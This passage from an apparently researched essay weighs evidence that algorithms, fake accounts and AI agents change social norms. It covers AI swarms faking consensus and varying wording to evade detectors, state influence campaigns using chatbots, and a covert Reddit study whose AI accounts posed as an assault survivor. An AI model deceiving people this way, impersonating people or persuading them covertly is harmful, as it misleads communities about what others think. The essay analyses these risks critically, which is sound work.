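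The asymmetry is also less certain for some opinions than for others. On the Trump investigations, the estimates were a rise of 5.5 points after switching on and a fall of 1 point after switching off, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true effects could be the same size. The evidence of a difference is better for policy priorities, which moved slightly in the conservative direction in both cases.

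If the explanation is right, a fairly short period of algorithmic recommendations can leave people with different sources, so a rapid shift could outlast the recommendations that caused it. Seven weeks is too short to show whether opinions would keep moving, settle or drift back over several years.

### Facebook, Instagram and a more targeted experiment

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several experiments on its platforms Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. This changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In related experiments, the researchers removed reshared posts, showed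 fewer posts from like-minded sources or took out political advertisements, and found no such effects either.

These experiments were large, some with more than 20,000 people, so chance is unlikely to explain the missing effects. Critics have pointed out that Meta was using emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the comparison may have contained less misinformation than usual.

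Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, found that people felt warmer toward the other party when their feeds showed less partisan hostility, and colder when their feeds showed more. During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension showed some participants fewer of these posts and others more. Participants rated the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and ratings shifted by about two points in each direction.

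The three sets of results can all be true because the researchers changed different things. The Meta teams adjusted feeds for people who had already been using the algorithm, in many cases for years. The participants who switched the algorithm off on X had also been using it already, and their opinions didn't change either. Opinions did change among the people who switched on an algorithm they hadn't been using.

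This doesn't explain why hostility stayed the same when the algorithm was turned on. But switching to the algorithmic feed changes many things at once. Users see more entertainment, less news and more activism, some of it from their own side. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party. In the 2024 preprint of their paper, they make this argument about earlier experiments, whose changes to the feed they describe as more diffuse.

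The effects may also be so small that some experiments detect them and others don't. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people over six months. Together, the rankings reduced an index of hostility by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues report that this gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so even this small narrowing equals about two and a half years of growth.

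### Which of these studies measured norms

Most of these studies measured opinions, feelings or posts. Only a few asked people what they thought others did or approved of.

| Study | What it measured | Which of the three it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Brady and colleagues, on likes | Outraged tweets | Public conduct |
| Brady and colleagues, on overestimated outrage | How angry others seemed and how appropriate outrage seemed | Perceived norm |
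| Lee and colleagues | Guesses about how many people post toxic comments | Perceived norm (what others do) |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Policy priorities, views on current events | Private judgement |
| Guess and colleagues | Political attitudes and polarisation | Private judgement |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Warmth towards the other party | Private judgement |
| Stray and colleagues | Hostility, and beliefs about others' support for partisan violence | Private judgement and perceived norm |

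Survey answers may differ from what people really think, so they only approximate "private judgement". Still, the X experiment can't show that people thought their neighbours had become more conservative, or that they felt freer to express views they had kept to themselves.

Stray and colleagues came closest to measuring a harmful norm when they asked participants how many people they thought supported violence against political opponents. Six months of altered feeds did not detectably change the answers or participants' own support for violence. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a study of 664 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from randomly chosen users for six weeks. They found no evidence that this made people see society as less hostile.

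These null results are evidence against the claim that ranking strongly controls what people believe about one another. But both experiments made feeds milder, and the X experiment suggests that removing an influence may not reverse its earlier effects. Participants had already used social media for years, and they used the altered feeds only on desktop computers and could still see their usual feeds on their phones. No comparable experiment has made feeds suggest that most people approve of violence, and doing so would raise serious ethical concerns.

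There is good evidence that people in an artificial setting can learn a norm of expression from a feed within minutes, but the evidence that ranking on real platforms changes what people think others will tolerate is much weaker.

### Video recommendations and extremism

Another worry is that video platforms' recommendations might lead viewers step by step from ordinary politics to extremism. In *Auditing radicalization pathways on YouTube* (2020), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analysed more than 70 million comments and found that many people who commented on milder channels later commented on far-right ones. Comment data can't show whether recommendations caused this shift.

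Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, separated the effect of recommendations from users' own choices more directly. They programmed automated accounts to watch the same videos that real users had watched. After a while, some accounts kept copying the users' choices while others switched to following the recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the users had chosen. The difference was largest for users who watched the most partisan material.

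So people seem to have found extreme videos more by looking for them than by following the algorithm's recommendations. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion after tracking what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube. Extremist channels were watched mostly by a small group who already had high levels of racial or gender resentment, and who often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links from elsewhere. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for such videos.

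Both studies date from after 2019, when YouTube changed its system to recommend harmful material less often, so they can't rule out that the earlier system did more to radicalise people. People may also have subscribed to channels because of old recommendations, as with the accounts they followed on X. And an average can hide a small number of people whom recommendations led to extremism. A few such people are enough for a terrorist attack, but changing a population's norm would take many more.

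Experiments on opinions have also found little effect. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and gave some users one-sided recommendations. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, these recommendations had limited effects on people's policy views. Each person used the site only briefly, so the experiments could have missed slow changes. On present evidence, recommendations probably do more to help committed viewers find extreme material than to win ordinary viewers over to extreme views.

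### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) looked for a link between Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany, where more than a million asylum seekers had arrived in 2015 and 2016. They measured weekly anti-refugee feeling on Facebook using posts about refugees on the page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany. To estimate how much people in each town used Facebook, they counted local users of a nonpolitical page, the one for the chocolate spread Nutella.

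In weeks with more anti-refugee posts, attacks rose more in towns with high Facebook use than in otherwise similar towns. Something else, such as a crime in the news, could still have caused this by angering people who happened to live in those towns. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at periods when Facebook or the local internet connection broke down. These outages were unrelated to how much people in a town disliked refugees, just as hills in Rwanda were unrelated to how much villagers disliked the Tutsi. During the outages, the link between online hostility and attacks weakened or disappeared.

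This is fairly good evidence that social media contributed to some attacks. The study measures conduct, and several mechanisms could explain the result. Posts might have persuaded readers that refugees were dangerous, convinced people who already hated refugees that others would approve, or helped attackers find one another. The study also concerns social media as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of having a Facebook page at all.

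These attacks did not amount to a new norm either, since German law still punished them and only a tiny part of the population took part. They show that online hostility can affect what the people most willing to attack do in a country with working courts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite this research alongside later evidence that reducing the supply of hateful posts can reduce hate crime.

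### Myanmar

In Myanmar, the state carried out most of the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. In August 2017, after an armed Rohingya group attacked police posts, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against Rohingya villages. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. For years before this, nationalist monks, politicians and military officers had used Facebook to describe the Rohingya as invaders, animals and a threat to Buddhism.

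In 2018, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. Its chair had told reporters earlier that year that social media had played a determining role, but in its report the mission was more cautious and called for an independent investigation of how far posts had led to violence.

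Facebook commissioned its own review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which published it later in 2018. The review found that people had used the platform to incite violence and coordinate harm, and Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent this. The review also placed the problem in the context of Myanmar's weak legal protections and long-standing ethnic conflict, which no company could have fixed alone.

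Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) makes the strongest claim about algorithms. It concludes that Facebook's systems actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company contributed substantially to the atrocities. The report draws on interviews with refugees and on internal company documents that a former employee released. One document concerned a video of a leading anti-Rohingya monk, whom Facebook had already banned. More than 70% of the video's views came from automatic suggestions of what to watch next. This is direct evidence that the software spread the video to people who weren't looking for it, but the document dates from 2020, three years after the killings, and it can't show what viewers did afterwards.

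All three investigations found that Facebook carried a great deal of incitement and did little to stop it. They differ on how much to blame the ranking, and none estimated how many fewer people would have died or fled without it. Such an estimate would require comparing places whose exposure to Facebook differed for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Rwanda's hills created such differences for the radio station RTLM by blocking its signal in some places, but Facebook reached people across Myanmar through mobile phones, and users chose which pages to follow. Phone companies built their networks gradually after 2014, which might offer a comparison, although they presumably started with richer and more populous areas.

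The outcome would be just as hard to measure, because Myanmar has no court records like those used to count Rwanda's perpetrators village by village. Soldiers under orders, often far from home, did most of the killing in 2017, so Facebook use in the villages they attacked would reveal little about why they did it. If the posts mattered, it may have been mainly because they convinced commanders that the public would support the campaign, or discouraged other citizens from objecting. Both effects would have been national, so a comparison between districts would miss them.

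Hatred of the Rohingya also predated Facebook. In 2012, when very few people in Myanmar had internet access, violence between Buddhists and Muslims in the same region drove about 140,000 people from their homes, most of them Rohingya. Facebook therefore did not start the persecution, but it may still be one reason so few people in Myanmar opposed it five years later. Surveys from those years of what people privately thought of the Rohingya, and what they believed their neighbours thought, might have helped settle that question.

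## Artificial accounts and the appearance of agreement

A ranked feed can exaggerate how many people hold an opinion, but the people it shows are mostly real. Artificial accounts present invented people as real ones, and when enough of them express the same view, they create a false appearance of agreement, called synthetic consensus.

Artificial accounts can mislead people about how many others hold a view, even when every claim they make about the issue is true. Suppose 60 residents comment online on a plan to clear a migrant camp from their town, and 18 of them (30%) support it. Someone then adds 40 artificial accounts, each giving a different and accurate reason for clearing the camp, such as the cost of policing it. Support now appears to be 58 out of 100. Fact-checking the claims about the camp would not reveal the deception.

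If n real people comment, a share s of them support the plan, and an operator adds a artificial supporters, then

apparent support = (s × n + a) ÷ (n + a)

The operator needs n × (1 − 2s) accounts to bring apparent support up to half, which is 24 in this example. If only 5% of the residents supported the plan, the operator would need 54, so a fringe view takes little more than twice as many accounts as a fairly common one. This calculation assumes that readers judge support by counting accounts and believe that each one belongs to a real resident. In a small town, they might notice that they have never met any of these people.

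### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI could make synthetic consensus cheaper to produce and harder to recognise. Their article in Science reviews the risk and reports no new experiment. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that keep the same identities and memories over time and pursue a shared goal while varying their wording. Under this definition, the agents also adjust to how people respond, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

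Fake accounts are not new, but the article describes five advances. AI agents can coordinate without a person directing each step. They can find receptive communities and address each in its own style of language. Their posts vary enough to escape detectors that look for suspiciously similar behaviour. They may learn from people's reactions which messages work. And they can stay active in a community for years, gradually changing how its members talk.

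Some of what the article describes has already happened. Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory experiments, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of little-visited websites, apparently so that language models will be trained on them. None of these examples shows a swarm changing a population's views through false consensus. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) supports the point about coordination, but it describes a simulation, which can't show how people would react.

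These harms are projections, which Schroeder and colleagues call "conditional claims". They expect people who see an apparent majority to move towards it. In the extreme case, coordinated efforts to cast doubt on courts and elections could lead the public to accept emergency rule. They think these harms are more likely where platforms reward engagement over authenticity, and less likely if people move to smaller communities or rely more on verified news outlets.

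Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to flood journalists, politicians and dissidents with abuse that looks spontaneous, until some of them withdraw from public life. If this worked, it might do more to create a false consensus than adding supporters would, because readers would find hardly anyone disagreeing. Artificial supporters can outnumber real opponents but leave them visible, and in Asch's experiments a single dissenter greatly weakened the majority's influence.

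### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite a campaign that seems to have achieved little. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American users several times during the election campaign and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds (*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, 2023).

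They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from these accounts. But 1% of users in the sample, about 15 people, had 70% of the exposures. In the last month before the vote, users' feeds contained on average four posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already leaned towards Donald Trump.

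Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views on eight policy issues or in how they voted. Their model-based estimate of the campaign's effect on Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the posts had no effect, and its estimates depend heavily on the few users who saw a lot of them. It also covered only Twitter. More importantly for norms, the survey measured people's own views and where they thought the candidates stood. It didn't measure what they thought other Americans believed, which a crowd of fake accounts should change first. The results are therefore strong evidence against large effects on private judgement and voting, but much weaker evidence about the perceived norm.

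Schroeder and colleagues argue that cost and speed limit human operators, and that AI could remove these limits. It probably could, but it isn't clear that these limits explain the result. Most people saw the Russian posts because an ordinary account they followed had shared them, so the posts tended to reach people who were already in like-minded networks. Writing a hundred times as many posts might not change that, but joining other communities and winning trust there could. The 2016 campaign tests this part of the warning least.

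### Campaigns run with AI

Operators have since begun to use AI in real campaigns. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that the posts blamed new data centres for higher electricity prices, and it calls the debate over them legitimate. This comes close to a pure case of synthetic consensus, since many real Americans were making the same complaint. OpenAI has an interest in the debate because it needs data centres.

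Three months later, the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had gone further. US officials and security researchers told the reporters, who describe the campaigns as crude, that hundreds of AI agents had opened fake accounts on several platforms and filled them with false posts, with minimal human involvement.

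*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless stated in October that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. The two claims may be compatible, because an agent that opens accounts and posts slogans is autonomous in one sense but may not keep up a persona for months or adapt to the people it meets.

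Counting accounts is much easier than measuring their effect on readers. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, mention that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts. That figure doesn't show whether millions of people read the accounts' posts or almost nobody did. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a study in which readers found a campaign's AI-assisted articles as plausible as its earlier ones, even though the campaign was producing more of them. But readers can find an article plausible without changing their opinions.

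The two researchers whom Jackson interviewed came closer to measuring an effect. They followed invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches, to see whether a Russian campaign could change what people talk about. A campaign could do this without persuading anyone. Attention also matters for norms, since a minority's supposed crimes may come to seem like the main issue of the day. But searches don't show belief, because people also look up stories they doubt.

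Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a field experiment that gave some of its 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. One openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert effect may have been small because people who choose their own topics give a chatbot few openings. The experiment used a single chatbot, though, so it didn't test what happens when many apparently independent people say the same thing.

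Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. In one study he cites, from June 2026, the best models moved people's views about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But nobody seems to have measured whether an AI-run campaign changed what people across a population believed their neighbours approved of, so the lack of evidence that such campaigns work is only a modest reason to think they fail.

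### The Reddit experiment

Artificial accounts can at least pass as people and persuade people in individual arguments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. Users post opinions for others to challenge and award a symbol called a delta to any reply that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) is the researchers' own summary of the results.

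| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that knew the poster's inferred age, sex, politics and so on | 18% |
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful replies | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

Personal information made no detectable difference, as in the larger experiments on political chatbots. The gap between AI and ordinary users is harder to interpret. The researchers assigned posts to the three kinds of AI at random, but the 3% came from ordinary users' replies to other posts, some of which were presumably written in haste. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that were later deleted. If none of the people who wrote the excluded posts had changed their minds, and deletions were spread evenly across the three kinds of AI, the best AI's rate would be about 8%.

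Posters on this forum have also asked for counterarguments, unlike most people who hold a moral conviction. The experiment tested persuasion by a single account replying to a single poster, not the effect of many fake accounts appearing to agree. It is relevant to synthetic consensus mainly because, according to the researchers, no user ever said they suspected AI had written the replies.

The forum's users had not agreed to take part. The accounts used invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. After the researchers disclosed the experiment, the forum's moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to advise against publication. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database,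 they rejected the argument that the experiment was justified because nobody had done one like it before.

The researchers had a serious scientific reason for working in secret. Paid volunteers may react differently when they know they are being observed. The researchers' summary also argues that platforms need to prepare for people with worse intentions to use the same methods. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher checked every reply for harmful content before it was posted. But that check did not protect a user who confided in an AI account posing as a survivor of assault. The researchers could also have asked for volunteers in advance without saying which replies would come from AI, though this would have made the study somewhat less realistic.

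According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university at first stood by its approval but warned the principal investigator. It then said the results would not be published and that it was investigating. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes Reddit's top lawyer calling the work "improper and highly unethical". A realistic test of synthetic consensus would face even stronger objections, because it would have to mislead a whole community about what its members think.

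### Conventions among language models

Laboratory groups avoid this problem, and some contain no people. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had copies of one language model play the naming game in which Centola and colleagues had found a tipping point among people. Each copy could see only its own last few encounters. Groups of 24 settled on a shared name, usually within 15 rounds, and so did groups of 200.

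Some names won more often than expected by chance, even when a single copy of the model showed no preference between them. The bias appeared only when the copies interacted, so testing one copy would not have revealed it.

The researchers then added agents that always used a different name. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had settled on. These models are now old, but the range makes it hard to believe that AI agents have a single tipping point. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) similarly found that one model changed its answer when a minority of its peers disagreed, while another did so only when more than 70% disagreed. A person running a swarm therefore can't assume that it will keep following its instructions, since other accounts might influence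 it.

### Groups of people and AI agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and language models together in groups of 24 and varied how many members were AI agents. Over 40 rounds, members met in changing pairs, and each described the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces in one English sentence. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money when the sentences were more similar. The researchers told the people that some partners might be AI, but not how many.

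The last column shows how similar the members' descriptions were in the final round, on a scale where 1 would mean identical.

| Share of AI agents | Number of people | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 |

Three agents among 21 people seem to have helped the group agree, apparently by adapting to the people's way of describing the figure. When agents made up a third or half of the group, neither side fully adapted to the other and agreement fell. At 75% the group agreed again, but on the agents' way of describing the figure. The descriptions used words such as "rabbit" and "sit" where people led, and "triangle" and "asymmetrical" where agents led.

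The agents were copies of the same model, so their first descriptions were already much more alike than the people's, and they changed their descriptions less from round to round. People who kept seeing similar descriptions moved towards them, although the agents had no plan to take over. A crowd of AI accounts all running on the same model could thus pull a group in one direction without anyone coordinating it.

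Chen and colleagues write that agents making up 33.3% of a group contributed 60.7% of the final words. The figure is easy to misread, because it adjusts for the size of each side:

score = (A ÷ 0.333) ÷ (A ÷ 0.333 + H ÷ 0.667)

Here A and H are how often agents and people used a word in the first few rounds after it appeared, counting only words that lasted to the end. A score of 50% would mean that agents and people used these words equally often per head, and 60.7% means that an agent used them about one and a half times as often as a person did. The agents accounted for roughly 44% of the early uses, which is more than their share of the group but not a majority.

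After the game, people looked back at some of their partners' descriptions and rated how willing they would be to adopt them. Allowing for other factors, they were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, when they thought the partner was an AI. In the group with 75% agents, this reluctance reversed. Yet people in that group also agreed less with the description the group had settled on. They seem to have gone along with wording they didn't much like, a small-scale example of public behaviour changing more than private judgement.

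There was only one group at each proportion, and the evidence for the reversal comes from six people. Members of a group also influence one another, so they aren't independent observations, and the paper's significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. The drop in agreement at one third has somewhat better support. It also appeared in two other groups where the researchers told the agents to be more accommodating or more stubborn, but not in a group with a weaker model. The exact proportions probably depend on the model.

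Making a third of the agents stubborn reduced agreement here, whereas in the naming game a committed minority of about a quarter got the group to adopt its name. One possible reason is that each stubborn agent stuck to its own wording, while Centola's confederates all pushed the same name.

The participants were students at Chinese universities writing in English, and some may have copied the agents because their English looked reliable. A larger objection is that describing a shape isn't a moral matter. Someone who gives up "rabbit" for "triangle" earns more and hurts nobody. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out emotional investment and differences in power. Someone asked to agree that a group of neighbours should lose their homes has a moral reason to refuse, which no participant had. The experiment can't show whether any number of AI agents would overcome that resistance,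 or how many it would take.

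## From changed individuals to a changed norm

An AI system could change many people's moral views, one at a time, without changing a norm. A norm depends on what people expect of one another, while most experiments on chatbots and feeds measured only what each participant thought or did. Premise 4 is that the effects of AI are large enough, last long enough and push enough people the same way to change a whole population's norm. This step is easy to take for granted because it seems natural that a population changes when its members do.

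### Opinions and norms can move separately

Suppose chatbots persuade 60% of a profession's members over a year that some harsh practice is acceptable. Each conversation is private, so each member may think nobody else has changed their mind. At meetings they keep condemning the practice and hear everyone else condemn it too. Average opinion has changed substantially, but the perceived norm and public conduct haven't.

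Mittal, Constantino and Vasconcelos (2024), in *Anticonformists catalyze societal transitions and facilitate the expression of evolving preferences*, simulated a similar situation, in which people gained from choosing as their neighbours did and could see their neighbours' choices but not their preferences. At first everyone preferred option A, and then preferences gradually moved to option B. When the pressure to conform was strong enough, the population stayed with A long after everybody preferred B. Adding some people who enjoy being different let the others switch to B, and the change was faster when the added people had many connections.

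People can also sustain a norm they privately dislike by punishing those who break it. *Modelling social norms* calls this false enforcement. If a chatbot persuades a doctor that a forbidden practice is acceptable, the doctor might still report a colleague for it, if only to avoid suspicion.

The reverse can happen when people wrongly believe that many others are already taking part in something. Those who were only waiting for others to take part then join in. Their participation is real, so the next group has a better reason to join than they did. The false belief is needed only to start the process, and nobody has to change their mind about whether the practice is right.

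### An illustration with invented numbers

Granovetter's threshold model, in which each person joins once a large enough share of others has joined, can include this kind of mistake. Suppose people's thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The average person then joins once 40% of the population is taking part, and about two-thirds of people have thresholds between 25% and 55%. Suppose also that everyone overestimates participation by the same amount, d. Then

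r(t + 1) = F(r(t) + d)

where r(t) is the share taking part at step t and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at or below x. Starting from nobody, participation settles at these levels.

| Overestimate (d) | Share who end up taking part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 0.10 | 4% |
| 0.12 | nearly everyone |

Once the overestimate, d, exceeds about 0.11, each group that joins is large enough to bring in the next. With a smaller overestimate, the process runs out of people who are ready to join. With d at 0.12, participation is only 13% after eight steps and 20% after ten, but it reaches 54% after twelve and 96% after thirteen. For most of that time, an observer would see a minority practice growing slowly.

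The same equation applies to a chatbot that changes people's own views. Only the gap between a person's threshold and the participation they see matters, so lowering everyone's threshold by ten points has the same effect as exaggerating participation by ten points. A chatbot could therefore make everyone noticeably more willing to join, and 96% of them would still not do so. Lowering thresholds by another two points would lead almost everyone to join.

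Correcting the mistake afterwards wouldn't reverse the change in this example. Once nearly everyone takes part, people with accurate information would see that participation is high. They would have to underestimate it by about 31 points before participation collapsed again.

Where the break occurs depends heavily on the assumptions. If the standard deviation is 0.10 instead of 0.15, the break occurs at an overestimate of about 19 points, and if it is 0.20, at less than five points. If only half the population misjudges participation, the break rises to about 16 points. If 30% of people would refuse whatever others did, it rises to 14 points, and participation then stops at 70%.

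Such a jump can also start without misperception, if enough people take part from the outset. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) models this case. For one spread of thresholds centred on 50%, final participation jumps from about a quarter of the population to all of it when the share of these starters passes one ninth.

All this shows only that such a jump is possible, not how likely it is.

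### What is known about real thresholds

A threshold model can predict tipping well when researchers know what people stand to gain and lose. Andreoni and colleagues correctly predicted the outcome in 96% of their laboratory groups, where they had set the rewards and penalties themselves. Outside the laboratory, researchers usually see only whether a person joined given how many others were taking part, not what that person would have done if the number had been different.

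Nobody seems to have measured thresholds for a norm that permits serious harm. The closest measurement is probably in *Eliciting Thresholds for Interdependent Behavior* (Janas, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2024), which studied support for affirmative action among more than 5,000 American adults. Most participants made their support depend on how many others gave theirs, and their thresholds varied widely. Affirmative action is a morally contested public policy, though, and people may be much less willing to follow others in persecuting a neighbour.

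The shape of the curve is uncertain too. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues, 2025), 399 people decided whether to take a sure 100 points or draw a ball from an urn that might pay 300. For each urn, they made this choice once for every possible number of other participants who had chosen to draw, from zero to four. Many people drew, or refused to draw, whatever the others did, so a smooth bell curve doesn't fit the distribution of thresholds well.

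People also relied on one another more when they knew less. Others' choices affected the decisions of 14% of participants when 90% of the balls were visibly winners, and 58% when half the balls in such an urn were hidden. If this carries over to moral questions, people would be easiest to sway where they are unsure what is right, and a chatbot that made them more confident in their own view could make a cascade less likely. But Lazzaro and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to morally charged behaviour. Participants also chose in private, with no pressure to fit in.

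Thresholds for one kind of decision are a poor guide to thresholds for another. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (2024) found that people acted independently of others more often when deciding whether to support a policy than whether to adopt an app. This is mildly reassuring, since supporting a policy is closer to taking a moral position.

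Seeing more participants can even put people off joining. Before a protest in Hong Kong, Cantoni, Yang and their co-authors gave some people truthful information about how many others planned to attend. Those who then expected a larger turnout became less likely to go, apparently because they thought the protest could manage without them. Someone who finds persecution distasteful but useful might likewise leave it to others. The illustration above assumes this never happens.

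### Few models and many users

Chatbots already have enough users to matter for social norms. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (Elon University, 2026) reports that 27% of adult American internet users have significant emotional or social involvement with AI.

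We can infer little from these figures about how much moral influence chatbots have, because "advice" can include help with a cover letter. In the United States, Britain and Canada, nearly half of the young people in the Gallup survey had used AI at most a few times in the past month. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most have someone else to ask.

The number of different systems matters as much as the number of users. If 100 equally popular chatbots each pushed their users five points in a random direction, the pushes would mostly cancel out and average opinion would typically move by about half a point (5 ÷ √100). If everyone used the same chatbot, average opinion would move by the full five points. Most human advice resembles the case with 100 chatbots. A priest or uncle who gives bad advice influences a few dozen people, and other people get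 different advice from their own priests and uncles.

Companies can also change a chatbot for all its users at once. A newspaper can change its editorial line overnight too, but its readers can see the change and argue about it. If an update made a chatbot slightly more tolerant of some kind of harm, each user would see only their own conversations, and it might take a while for anyone to notice the pattern.

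Private use also gives chatbots more time with each person than most propaganda has had. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that brief contact with an untrusted stranger is unlikely to change important behaviour, partly because people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly in our evolutionary past. It points out that friends and partners probably influence people much more, but that their influence is limited by the time they can give. An AI companion doesn't have that limit. The paper compares a future chatbot to a charismatic and opinionated spouse, which is plausible for a few users but doesn't fit how most people use chatbots today.

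A model's influence could also reach later models through training data, which includes text that people wrote after talking to earlier models and text that those models produced. A view that one model slightly favours could then become more common in the text used to train the next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models this feedback loop and finds that it can leave a population confident in a false belief if people trust the AI too much. The paper also reports that the range of concepts in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, narrowed around the release of new model versions, which it calls partial support for its hypothesis. The narrowing could have other causes, and it isn't a change in a moral norm.

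### If everyone borrowed one model's judgement

Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, come closest to tracing how a model's moral judgements could affect a population's conduct. They gave 21 language models 43,200 short descriptions of somebody helping or refusing to help a person whose reputation was given as good or bad. The models had to call the person who helped or refused good or bad.

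Nearly all the models judged it good to help a person of good reputation and bad to refuse. Some made the same judgment about people of bad reputation, while others judged both helping and refusing them to be good. A few leaned towards judging it bad to help them.

The researchers then simulated 100 people who met repeatedly and could give up a small amount to provide someone else with a benefit five times as large. Some people always helped, some never did, and some helped only those with good reputations. People tended to copy whichever strategy brought the largest gains. Everyone judged others by the same rule, and the amount of helping differed greatly depending on what that rule was.

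| Rule | Helping someone of bad reputation | Refusing to help them | Share of encounters in which people helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Under shunning, anyone who meets a person of bad reputation gets a bad reputation too, whatever they do, so bad reputations spread until few people are left to help. Most of the models fell between image score and simple standing, and newer ones tended to be closer to simple standing.

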